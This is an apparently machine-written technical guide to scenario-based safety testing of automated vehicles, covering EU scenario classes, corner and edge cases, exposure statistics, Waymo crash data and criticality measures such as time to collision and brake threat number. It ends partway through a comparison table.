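# Separating Baseline Scenarios from Critical Scenarios When Testing Safety-Critical Automated Systems

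## What baseline scenarios, critical scenarios and corner cases are

Scenario-based testing checks whether an automated system is safe enough to use. Engineers describe situations the system will meet, run it through them in simulation, on a test track or in real operation, and judge its behaviour. Makers of automated cars turned to this method because the older one, counting kilometres driven without an accident, does not scale. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, consider the older method infeasible for cars that drive without constant human supervision, because it requires driving too far. Testers of aircraft and military systems also use scenarios.

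Most situations that a safety-critical automated system encounters are baseline scenarios, which are foreseeable and ordinary and call for no emergency action. EU vehicle law calls them "nominal". A critical scenario carries a raised risk of harm or mission failure and typically requires the system to act promptly. Testers need both kinds, because a car that brakes well in emergencies may still drift out of its lane in ordinary driving. The line between the two is harder to draw, partly because "critical", "edge case" and "corner case" have different meanings in different documents.

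### From scene to test case

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, and every vehicle and person, with their position and speed at one instant. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021) take this definition from earlier work by Ulbrich and colleagues in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*. They also show that the field needed its own definition because the software-testing standard IEEE 829 gives "scenario" three meanings, one of them simply a group of test cases, and none of them fits automated driving.

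Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a slower car merging into the lane ahead of the automated car on a motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as 80 to 130 km/h for the automated car, 40 to 100 km/h for the merging car, and a gap of 5 to 150 m between them when it merges. A logical scenario with ranges V₁, …, Vₙ covers the space V₁ × … × Vₙ, which is a box when there are three parameters. A concrete scenario is a single point in that space, such as the automated car driving at 90 km/h and the other car merging at 50 km/h with a gap of 100 m. A concrete scenario becomes a test case once the tester adds pass and fail criteria.

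A cut-in can be a baseline or a critical scenario, depending on values such as the gap between the cars. Here the automated car is 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) faster than the car cutting in. The time to collision (TTC) is the time until the two cars touch if both keep their speed and path. In this case it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. With a gap of 100 m, the TTC is 9 seconds, and the automated car can match the other car's speed in time by decelerating at about 0.6 m/s², which is little more than easing off the accelerator. With a gap of 10 m, the TTC is 0.9 seconds, and the automated car has to brake ten times as hard, even if it reacts instantly.

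A tester has to decide where between 100 m and 10 m a cut-in becomes critical. This requires a criticality measure and a threshold. Criticality is the combined risk to everyone involved if the present situation continues, and a criticality measure is a formula that assigns a scene or scenario a number representing some aspect of that risk. The threshold is the value at which a scenario counts as critical. Neurohr and colleagues write the measure as κ, scaled from 0 to 1, and the threshold as c, so the critical scenarios are the points in the box where κ ≥ c. The shape of that region depends on the measure and on the simulator that produced the motion, so changing either can move the same cut-in from one class to the other.

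The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the makers designed the system, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. It limits what a tester has to consider. For a car whose ODD is dry motorways, a snowstorm is outside the ODD, and the car should recognise this and stop safely. In practice, the boundary is often unclear. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers and found no explicit ODD definition in any of them. They also knew of no method for defining an ODD completely.

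### The three classes in European law

EU law has contained a classification of scenarios for driverless vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lays down how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and Article 2 has three classes:

- Nominal traffic scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations within the ODD. The system's interactions with other traffic are non-critical and it stays in normal operation.
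- Critical scenarios relate to edge cases, which the Commission glosses as unexpected conditions "with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", and to operational insufficiencies. The causes may lie in traffic, in the environment (heavy rain, low sun glaring into cameras), in human factors or in faulty communication, "leading to emergency operation".
- Failure scenarios are those in which a component of the driving system or the vehicle fails. They may lead to normal or emergency operation, depending on whether the minimum level of safety survives.

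Emergency operation, in turn, means operation during events that require prompt action to limit harm to people or property.

The definition of "critical" combines how rare a condition is, how weak the system is in it, and whether it calls for an emergency response, but a condition can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. On a busy motorway, a merge 10 m ahead is not an event of exceptionally low probability, and a well-built car may have no weakness there, but it clearly calls for emergency braking. A car may also meet something nobody expected and deal with it by slowing down gently. The wording also leaves unclear whether the phrase about emergency operation applies to the whole list of causes or only to the end of it.

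The Commission's usage favours the emergency reading. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which added rules for automated valet parking, puts "emergency operation" in brackets after the heading on critical scenarios. The amendment changed three other definitions in Article 2 but not those of the three classes. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the guide from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives no guidance on the performance requirements for nominal, critical or failure scenarios. There is an equation for the collisions a car must avoid, but much of the sorting is left to the manufacturer, who has to document the selection of scenarios in the application, and to the authority that reviews it.

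The same three-way split is now spreading beyond Europe. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a guidance document for the new rules, dated 13 November, which covers driving in nominal, critical and failure situations.

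### Rare, dangerous, difficult, complex

Four properties of a scenario often occur together, and people slide from one to another without noticing. Each can occur alone.

A car with Andorran number plates on a road in northern Finland is rare, but not dangerous, difficult or complex. Tailgating on a motorway is dangerous, and Zhang and colleagues use it as their example of a situation in which a hazard is very likely to turn into harm. But it happens every day, involves two vehicles, and is easy to detect with a sensor that measures distance. A light haze over an empty road may be difficult for a particular system whose cameras stop recognising objects in it, although a human driver would barely notice the haze and there is nobody to hit. A dozen cars changing lanes one after another at a busy interchange is complex, but it is also ordinary and quite manageable when each car is well ahead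 and indicating.

How often a situation occurs is a poor guide to how difficult it is. Stopped school buses are routine in American traffic, yet Koopman (2026), an automated-vehicle safety engineer, describes a robotaxi that drove past one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights on and its stop signs out. A remote assistant in Michigan was asked whether this was a school bus with active signals and answered no, and the robotaxi then passed the bus.

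Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, separate a scenario's difficulty from its criticality. They call a scenario "critical" based on how the tested vehicle performed in it, so testers can judge criticality only after running the test, and the same concrete scenario may be critical for one driving program but not for another. "Challenging" describes the scenario itself, regardless of the vehicle, and testers can judge it before any test. "Complex" refers to the part of the challenge that comes from the movements of surrounding traffic.

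They calculate complexity from 13 attributes, among them how predictable the other vehicles are, how much of the view they block and how many options they leave. Each attribute gets a value between 0 and 1 in every scene, and the score of the scenario is that of its worst scene:

C = max over all scenes i of (w₁aᵢ₁ + … + w₁₃aᵢ₁₃)

The weights w add up to 1. They come from a survey in which 25 experts rated the attributes and 20 of them also rated 20 filmed scenarios. The number of surrounding vehicles has a weight of only 0.01, so heavy traffic alone hardly makes a scenario complex.

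The team applied this to highD, a set of drone recordings of motorway traffic with 110,507 vehicles. About 61% of these vehicles (67,455) had a "challenger", another vehicle they had to react to in order to avoid a collision. Having to react to another vehicle is therefore normal, and a definition of "critical" that required only a reaction would cover most motorway driving.

The before-and-after distinction is useful because a tester who picks scenarios by low TTC from recordings of human drivers gets moments that went badly for those humans, and an automated car may get into trouble at different moments. But testers and regulators need some label before the test, and Ponn and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes complex scenarios lead to critical situations more often. EU law applies its classes in advance. On the emergency reading, it treats a merge 10 m ahead as a critical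 scenario, whereas Ponn and colleagues treat it as a challenging one that becomes critical only if the car handles it badly.

### Corner cases and edge cases

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific attention in design, and a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions. Their example of a corner case is an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian on the carriageway. An engineer may have tested each of these conditions but never all four together. An edge case doesn't have to be a combination, and can be a one-off road sign that no designer has seen. A corner case is not an edge case if the designers foresaw the combination and dealt with it.

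Whether an event is rare depends on the size of the fleet. Something that happens once in a million kilometres will probably never happen to a given driver, but a fleet of ten thousand robotaxis that each cover 200 km a day will encounter it twice a day on average.

Koopman's use of "edge case" is not entirely consistent. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a text drawn from the same paper, defines an edge case by whether it unexpectedly triggers a defect in the system, and includes light haze as an example. Haze is not rare, but few people, if any, were aware that it mattered.

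Other bodies define the pair differently. Kalisvaart's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) gathered several competing definitions on a notice board for a European workshop, and BSI, the British standards body, publishes another in *Edge case* (2022).

| Source | Corner case | Edge case |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman and colleagues | Combination of normal conditions | Rare situation that needs specific design attention |
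| DIN SAE SPEC 91381, on the board of Kalisvaart | Two or more values, each within the system's capabilities, that together form a rare and challenging condition | An extreme value, or the mere presence of some factor, that challenges the system |
| BSI | Combination of rare but plausible values | One rare but plausible value |

The two definitions classify some scenarios differently. Suppose the car merging at 50 km/h comes onto a wet road from the direction of a low sun. Koopman and colleagues would call this a corner case because each condition is normal on its own, while under the BSI definition it qualifies only if each condition is rare. Koopman and colleagues' definition is more useful for testing because it covers the scenarios that an engineer misses by checking one condition at a time.

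### Critical in what respect, and for which system

Most of the papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed give a measure of criticality but no definition. The reviewers therefore sorted the papers by the consequences of their scenarios. A safety-critical scenario is highly likely to cause a hazardous event. A function-critical scenario may make a function misbehave, whether or not anyone is in danger.

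The chain of events they draw up from the vehicle safety standards shows the difference most clearly. Glare, a triggering condition, makes the camera software miss the car ahead. If it misses the car in a single image, the tracking software will very likely fill the gap and the error will have no further effect. If the error persists, the vehicle does not brake when it should, which is a hazard. The hazard leads to harm only in a dangerous situation, such as a short gap to the car ahead. The haze is therefore function-critical over the empty road and may be safety-critical during a close merge.

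A scenario can also be mission-critical, meaning that it threatens the task whether or not it threatens anyone's safety. For example, in one test in the EU rules for valet parking, the tester places an object in the path of a self-parking car and then removes it. The car has to stop before the object and drive on when the path is clear. A car that stops but never drives on fails the test, even though it has hurt nobody. Operators of delivery drones or reconnaissance aircraft may worry most about this kind of failure.

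Whether a scenario is critical may also depend on the system's sensors and software. Zhang and colleagues note that heavy fog is critical for most camera-based systems that detect objects. Radar waves pass through fog with little loss, so the same fog may be a baseline condition for a function that relies on radar. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. A human driver would see a child, but whether the scene is an edge case for the robotaxi depends on what its developers trained it on. One manufacturer therefore cannot simply reuse another's list of critical scenarios. Some scenarios do apply across systems, such as a sudden cut-in, which Zhang and colleagues count as potentially critical for most of them.

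### The four areas of ISO 21448

Failure scenarios begin with something that breaks. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with the opposite case, in which every part works as built and the system is still dangerous because its specification or its abilities fall short. The standard has four areas for scenarios, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

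| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. They can move a known hazardous scenario into area 1 by improving the system, or remove it by narrowing the ODD, for example by keeping the cars off the road in haze. Area 3 is harder to deal with because nobody can give a current example of a scenario in it. According to Zhang and colleagues, an unknown critical scenario stems either from a factor that nobody had considered or from an unknown combination of familiar factors. Corner cases come from these combinations. A computer can search for them systematically, but it can vary only the factors that someone has put into the model.

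A scenario can be critical without being "hazardous" in this scheme. A merge 10 m ahead is critical because it leaves almost no time and demands an emergency response, but it belongs in area 1 if the car reliably survives it by braking hard.

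## Describe routine operation and measure how often each situation occurs

A baseline for driving consists of the situations a car will routinely meet, the right response to each, and how often each situation occurs. An appendix to the European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles gives a method for identifying the situations and responses, but the frequencies have to come from recorded traffic.

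### Listing situations and responses

The manufacturer starts from the operational design domain (ODD). It describes the road layout, the weather, any limits on operation and everything that can move, then lists what each object might do. The Commission's sample list includes ten possible events for other vehicles alone, from braking ahead to drifting across from the opposite lane. It also includes animals, debris and shopping trolleys.

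Next, the engineers pair each event with a response, which they take from the performance requirements and the traffic rules of the country. Some of the Commission's sample pairs are:

| Event | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead decelerates | Follow, decelerate, stop |
| Vehicle cuts in | Yield, decelerate, stop, follow |
| Vehicle ahead moves out of the lane | Accelerate, decelerate, stop |
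| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | Yield, decelerate, stop |
| Cyclist rides in a cycle lane | Shift within lane |

The sample has no response for animals or debris, so manufacturers have to work those out themselves. The responses it does have are very vague. When another car merges 100 m ahead, "decelerate" could mean easing off the accelerator or slamming on the brakes. The Commission's general duties narrow this down a little by requiring the car to anticipate cut-ins, change speed gently and avoid disrupting traffic. Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers have a normal limit of 2.4 m/s² on combined horizontal acceleration, but for ordinary cars the tester has to decide how much braking is too much.

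The last step is to choose values for the parameters, which for the cut-in are the two speeds and the gap. The manufacturer has to support its choices with evidence, such as recorded drives, accident data or studies of how people drive. One way to derive a critical scenario is to take a nominal one and move its parameter values to the ends of their ranges. Ciuffo and colleagues describe what is reasonably foreseeable as a continuum, but they don't put numbers on its levels. Another driver's braking may be expected, unreasonable but fairly likely, or extremely unlikely, such as full braking after a sudden cut-in on a clear, fast road.

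DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry, proposes that the regulator should list families of scenarios that represent common driving, and that the manufacturer should find the most severe cases within each family and show that the car handles them. The ministry warns against treating a pass on every listed scenario as proof of safety, since that would make the regulator responsible for having chosen the right scenarios. It also wants scenarios to test more than collision avoidance, including courtesies such as letting another driver merge.

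### Counting cut-ins

Testers need to know each scenario's exposure, meaning how often it occurs per hour or kilometre. If they know only that the gap ranges from 5 to 150 m, they can't tell whether a merge at 10 m happens every day or once in the life of a car. Aviation testers use encounter models to estimate exposure, and military testers use mission profiles.

To measure exposure, an analyst first defines the event precisely enough for a computer to find it in recordings. In the EU rules on avoiding collisions, a cut-in counts from the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane. The computer finds each cut-in, records the gap and the difference in speed between the vehicles, and divides the number of cut-ins by the distance driven.

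Suppose that 10,000 km of motorway recordings contain 2,000 cut-ins (both numbers are invented). The exposure is 0.2 per kilometre, or 18 per hour at 90 km/h, and chance alone makes this figure uncertain by only about 4% either way. Suppose also that in two of these cut-ins, the car merged 10 m or less ahead of another while travelling at least 40 km/h slower. The best estimate for such dangerous cut-ins is one per 5,000 km, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 1,400 km to one per 41,000 km. The recordings therefore give a much less precise estimate for dangerous cut-ins than for routine ones.

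Analysts often try to get around this by fitting a probability distribution to each parameter, which can go wrong in two ways.

One mistake is to treat the parameters as independent. If a tenth of all cut-ins have a gap of 10 m or less, and a tenth involve a car at least 40 km/h slower, then independence predicts that 1% have both, or 20 of the 2,000. The recordings in the example contain only two. Drivers who merge slowly may well wait for a bigger gap, in which case the independent model predicts ten times too many of these dangerous cut-ins. Next to a jammed exit lane, however, drivers may lose patience and pull out slowly into a small gap, and the model would then predict too few. The remedy is to fit a joint distribution to the gap and the speed difference, separately for free-flowing and congested traffic.

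The other problem is the thin tail, the region of extreme values where there is little data. Suppose the merging car is on average 10 km/h slower, with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. A normal distribution and a logistic distribution with these values look much alike in the middle. But for a difference of more than 50 km/h, the normal distribution gives about 3 in 100,000 cut-ins and the logistic about 70, so the choice of distribution changes the estimated exposure more than twentyfold. Seeing no such events among 2,000 cut-ins would hardly settle which distribution is right, because the expected number is 0.06 under the normal and 1.4 under the logistic.

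More data helps with both problems if it comes from the right conditions. A drone that films only on calm, dry days will never record a car cutting in during heavy rain. The automated car may also change how often it encounters a situation. If it leaves a longer gap to the car ahead than human drivers do, more people will probably merge into that gap. Recordings of human traffic therefore provide initial estimates, and the developer has to measure the rates again once the car is on the road.

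### Faults that show up in routine driving

Emergency tests mostly reward braking. A car that brakes hard for every shadow and plastic bag would do well in a merge at 10 m, and only ordinary driving would reveal its fault. The same is true of a car that waits endlessly at a junction, which blocks the traffic behind it but causes no collision. Some of the EU requirements address this kind of fault. For example, a car approaching a motorway exit must not slow down unnecessarily before it changes into the exit lane, and must then change lanes without undue delay.

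Testers who look only at collisions can also miss broken traffic rules. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes how three driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on a Californian freeway on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash count would not include them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

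Under the EU scheme, these would be failures in baseline scenarios, because a car has to deal with road works and police officers in nominal traffic. In its proposal, the French ministry considers plain rules, such as stopping at a stop sign, less of a challenge for scenario testing than vague ones, such as how to merge from a lane without priority. But "do not enter a closed lane" is a plain rule, and a car may break it because it fails to recognise the closure. A test set that skips plain rules would miss that problem.

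Waymo had also had similar incidents at freeway closures in May. These led to restrictions and corrective changes, and Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department still found "recurring incursions" into construction zones. A developer who fixes a fault like this has to test the fix on many different closures, then rerun the rest of the baseline to check whether the new software has made anything else worse.

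Routine driving suits such before-and-after comparisons because minor faults happen often enough to count. Suppose the old software brakes needlessly 10 times in 10,000 km and the new software does so 30 times over the same routes. If both versions had the same underlying rate of needless braking, a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 400 comparisons. A developer can therefore detect the change after 10,000 km, without waiting for a rear-end collision.

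### How much driving without a failure proves

Rare and severe outcomes are much harder to settle this way. Suppose a car has a constant rate of r failures per mile, and that failures are independent of each other. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If the car has driven n miles without a failure, the tester can reject every failure rate that would have given less than a 5% chance of that result. The borderline rate r satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. After a million miles without a failure, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below three per million miles, not that it is zero.

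By the same formula, the distance needed to show that a car is no worse than a human driver is 3 divided by the human rate. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. At the time, this made proving safety through test driving look hopeless.

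The European Commission mentions a different rate, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, as an indicative target for bringing driverless vehicles to market. By the same formula, demonstrating this rate would take 30 million hours of operation without a death. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the target is only an example, since it averages over buses, coaches, lorries and cars across the EU, and the accident data behind it do not separate careful drivers from the rest. They suggest that manufacturers could compensate with a stricter target.

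If one death occurs during testing, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the distance required in the American example rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, may take even longer. A car that caused half as many deaths per mile would need about 1.8 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. The formula also assumes a constant rate, so each major change to the software or the ODD in principle restarts the count. This is one reason testers also deliberately choose rare scenarios and use importance weights to correct for that choice.

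### What robotaxi mileage can settle in 2026

Waymo has published crash data for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares these crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most. The table lists these crash rates and how far a car would have to drive without such a crash to match human drivers.

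| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Miles needed with no such crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million |
| Death (US rate used by RAND) | 0.0109 | Not published | 275 million |

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. They were in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the counts are about 3 and 58. Even a count as low as 3 is informative, because it would be unlikely if the long-run average for that distance were above 9.

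Injury crashes at intersections were down by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes were down by only 48%. Needless braking would add to the rear-end crashes, although Waymo's figures do not include how many it caused.

Empty cars probably explain little of the difference in injury crashes. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. But Waymo says that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes with airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

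Minor crash rates are hard to compare between Waymo and human drivers, and more miles would not help because the crashes are reported differently. Waymo has to report even slight contact that causes damage, whereas well over half of human crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. In 41% of the Waymo collisions analysed, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo knows of no reliable human figure to compare this with.

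Waymo considers its mileage too low for a comparison of deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower rate with 95% confidence. Alphabet's chief executive announced in October that the total had since passed 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). That exceeds the 275 million miles required, but it would show a lower rate only if there had been no deaths, and only compared with a national rate that includes rural roads and freeways.

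Other fleets need many more miles. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis have driven 10 million miles, but it is unclear whether this includes miles with a human supervisor. Even if all of those miles were unsupervised and involved no serious injuries, they would be too few to show that the robotaxis' serious-injury rate is below the human rate in the table.

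Waymo's figures also pool all its software releases. The company points out that separating the releases would leave too little data for each, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. But MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how the cars handle a cut-in on a motorway.

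## Choose and calculate a criticality measure for driving

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) assesses 43 of the many criticality measures available to testers. Most of them calculate how close two road users come to a collision, based on their positions, their speeds and an assumption about how both will move next. The oldest date from the 1970s and are still widely used, according to *Ozone* (2026), which describes a platform for transport research.

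This example reuses the cut-in at 90 and 50 km/h (25 and 13.9 m/s), now with a gap of 20 m between the front of the automated car and the rear of the merging one.

### Time to collision and time headway

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed the time to collision (TTC) as a unit for detecting near misses. When one car follows another, the formula is

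TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂)

where d is the gap, v₁ the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. For the cut-in, this gives 20 / 11.1 = 1.8 seconds. If the car behind is no faster than the one in front, they never meet at their present speeds, and the TTC is infinite.

The formula takes little computation, needs no training data and has an obvious physical meaning. Its weakness is that it assumes both cars keep their speed. If the merging driver brakes at 4 m/s² right after pulling in, the cars collide after 1.4 seconds instead of 1.8. The assumption becomes less realistic over longer periods. When the gap is 100 m, for example, the merging driver has 9 seconds to speed up, and accelerating at only 1.5 m/s² would avoid a collision.

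Time headway (THW) is the time the car behind needs to reach the place where the car in front is now:

THW = d / v₁

For the cut-in, the headway is 20 / 25 = 0.8 seconds. The speed of the car in front does not appear in the formula, so the headway would also be 0.8 seconds if that car had merged at 90 km/h. Headway is therefore a good guide to how little time there is to respond if the car in front suddenly brakes, but a poor guide to whether the cars are already on a collision course. Two cars driving 10 m apart at 130 km/h have an infinite TTC but a headway of only 0.28 seconds.

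Testers should compare formulas, not just names. *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, which Douglas Gettman and Larry Head wrote for the US Federal Highway Administration, defines "TTC" for merging traffic as the time the car behind needs to reach the other car's current location, which is a headway. This formula gives 0.8 seconds for the cut-in, while the usual one gives 1.8. The report suggests 1.5 seconds as an example of an upper limit for keeping an event, so testers using that limit would keep this cut-in with the report's formula but discard it with the usual one.

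### Required deceleration and the brake threat number

Another way to measure the cut-in is by how hard the automated car has to brake. If the car in front keeps its speed, the car behind must lose the speed difference within the gap, which requires a constant deceleration of

a_req = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d) = (v₁ − v₂) / (2 × TTC)

For the cut-in, this is 11.1² / 40 = 3.1 m/s². If the car in front is itself braking, its deceleration has to be added, provided that it is still moving when the gap closes. With the merging car slowing at 2 m/s², the requirement rises to 5.1 m/s². (Anyone copying the car-following formula from Westhofen and colleagues will get zero for every such cut-in at constant speed, because it has a plus sign where it needs a minus.)

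The basic formula also assumes that the car brakes instantly, but any delay uses up part of the gap. After half a second at full speed, 14.4 m remain and the car has to brake at 4.3 m/s². After a full second, 8.9 m remain and it has to brake at 6.9 m/s². A tester should therefore include the delay of the system under test, since a delay that suits a human driver may be wrong for a computer.

The brake threat number (BTN) divides the required deceleration by what the car can achieve:

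BTN = a_req / a_available

With 6 m/s² of braking available, the cut-in has a BTN of 3.1 / 6, or about 0.5. At a BTN of 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. The BTN depends on the road surface. It is 0.77 on a wet road with 4 m/s² available, and 3.1 on ice with 1 m/s². The TTC is 1.8 seconds in all three cases. But to calculate the BTN, the tester has to know the road's grip, which drone recordings of traffic don't directly show.

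BTN also leaves out steering. If both cars are 1.8 m wide and directly in line, the automated car has to move 1.8 m sideways within 1.8 seconds, which takes a lateral acceleration of only 1.1 m/s². Swerving is therefore gentler than braking here, if the next lane is free. Dividing the required lateral acceleration by the available lateral acceleration gives the steer threat number. Human drivers rarely swerve in an emergency, but an automated car might, so a high BTN may overstate its danger.

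Merely avoiding contact is a low standard, since the formula for a_req has the two cars end up bumper to bumper. A variant called deceleration to safety time requires a gap of t_s seconds to be left at the end:

DST = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2(d − v₂t_s))

The cut-in requires braking at 4.7 m/s² if the tester wants half a second. A full second requires 10.1 m/s², which is more than the car can deliver. In practice, a car can brake more gently and let the gap grow again afterwards, so a high value doesn't always mean a collision is near.

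### Junctions and post-encroachment time

TTC suits car-following because both cars use the same strip of road, and a faster car behind will reach the one ahead unless one of them changes speed or direction. At a junction, the cars' paths cross, but they collide only if both are at the crossing point at the same time. In general, TTC is the smallest time t ≥ 0 at which the predicted positions of the two road users coincide, or infinite if there is no such time.

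Suppose the automated car is 30 m from the crossing point at 54 km/h, and another car is 25 m from it at 36 km/h, with both distances measured from the middle of the car. They reach the point after 2.0 and 2.5 seconds, so a model that treats cars as points gives an infinite time to collision (TTC). But if both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, they clip each other after 2.2 seconds. If the second car is 2 km/h slower, they miss by a tenth of a second, and the TTC jumps from 2.2 seconds to infinity even in the model with full-sized cars, although the danger has hardly changed.

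Post-encroachment time (PET) avoids this jump. The analyst marks the conflict area, the patch of road that both vehicles pass over, and measures the time between the first vehicle leaving it and the second entering it:

PET = t_enter(second) − t_exit(first)

In the near miss at the junction, PET is a tenth of a second. The analyst calculates it after the event, so it requires no assumption about future motion, but a car cannot use it to decide when to brake. A predictive version compares when the two vehicles will reach the crossing point, here 2.0 and 2.5 seconds, so it again needs a motion model.

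PET can also make an emergency look harmless. If a car brakes hard, stops just short of the conflict area and waits there for four seconds, the PET is more than four seconds. PET is also undefined if both vehicles are in the area at once, and it does not measure how fast they were going.

In a cut-in, the merging car doesn't leave the other car's path, so there is no single conflict area. FHWA's method calculates a PET for each location along the shared lane and keeps the smallest. If the automated car immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it matches the merging car's speed with 9.7 m to spare, and the smallest PET is 0.7 seconds.

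### Measures that allow for several futures

All the predictive measures so far follow one possible future. The worst time to collision (WTTC) takes the earliest collision among all the movements that the motion model permits:

WTTC = min over all possible pairs of paths of TTC

The WTTC is a reachability-based measure, so it depends on where each road user could get to. If the merging car can brake at 8 m/s² and the automated car can accelerate at 2 m/s², the worst case for the cut-in is that both happen at once, which gives a WTTC of 1.2 seconds. The measure rarely misses a critical situation, but it raises many false alarms. For two cars driving side by side 2 m apart, each able to swerve at 4 m/s², the WTTC is 0.7 seconds, so ordinary overtaking looks more critical than the cut-in.

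Reachability makes more sense for pedestrians, who can stop or turn almost instantly. TTC assumes that a pedestrian standing on the kerb will stay there. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) draws a zone around each pedestrian, based on a fast walking speed of 2.8 m/s, and shifts it slightly forward because turning round takes time. A pedestrian is critical if this zone overlaps the space that the vehicle could occupy. The paper also classes pedestrians on the road ahead as critical if they are within twice the vehicle's braking distance.

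*Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (Zipfl, Zöllner and colleagues, 2022) uses a less pessimistic set of futures, in which every driver follows the road and brakes. The braking ranges from immediate and as hard as possible to delayed and gentler. This range determines the area that each vehicle might occupy at each future moment. The "safety potential" adds up the overlaps between two vehicles' areas, weighting each overlap by how long the vehicle would still need to stop, so fast collisions count more than slow ones. The measure works at junctions and roundabouts as well as on motorways, but it cannot account for a swerve into the next lane.

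Probabilistic measures weight the futures by how likely they are. The crash potential index (CPI) calculates the chance that the car needs to brake harder than it can, then averages this over the scenario:

CPI = (1/T) ∫ P(a_req > a_available) dt

Here T is the length of the scenario. The available deceleration follows a normal distribution because brakes and road surfaces vary. Suppose its mean is 6 m/s² and its standard deviation is 1 m/s². At the moment of the cut-in, the chance that the car cannot brake at 3.1 m/s² is about 0.2%. On a wet road with a mean of 4 m/s² and the same standard deviation, the chance is 18%. The BTN for that wet road was 0.77, and from that alone one might conclude that the car can always stop in time.

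*PRISMA* (2023) describes a more flexible method, which simulates many ways the current situation could continue and estimates the risk from them. The simulation can include a model of the automated driving system, so that the result applies to that system rather than to a human driver. But the variations come from recorded data, so if the recordings contain few drivers who brake hard after merging, the simulation will probably understate that danger.

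### Why measures disagree, and what happens to severity

Three events show how much the choice of measure matters. The first is the cut-in. In the second, two cars drive at 130 km/h, 10 m apart. In the third, a car rolls at 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) towards a stationary car 3 m ahead. The last column gives how much each car's speed would change if the cars were equally heavy and neither driver reacted.

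| Event | TTC | Headway | Required deceleration | Change in speed on impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 1.8 s | 0.8 s | 3.1 m/s² | 5.6 m/s |
| Tailgating | Infinite | 0.28 s | 0 | No collision predicted |
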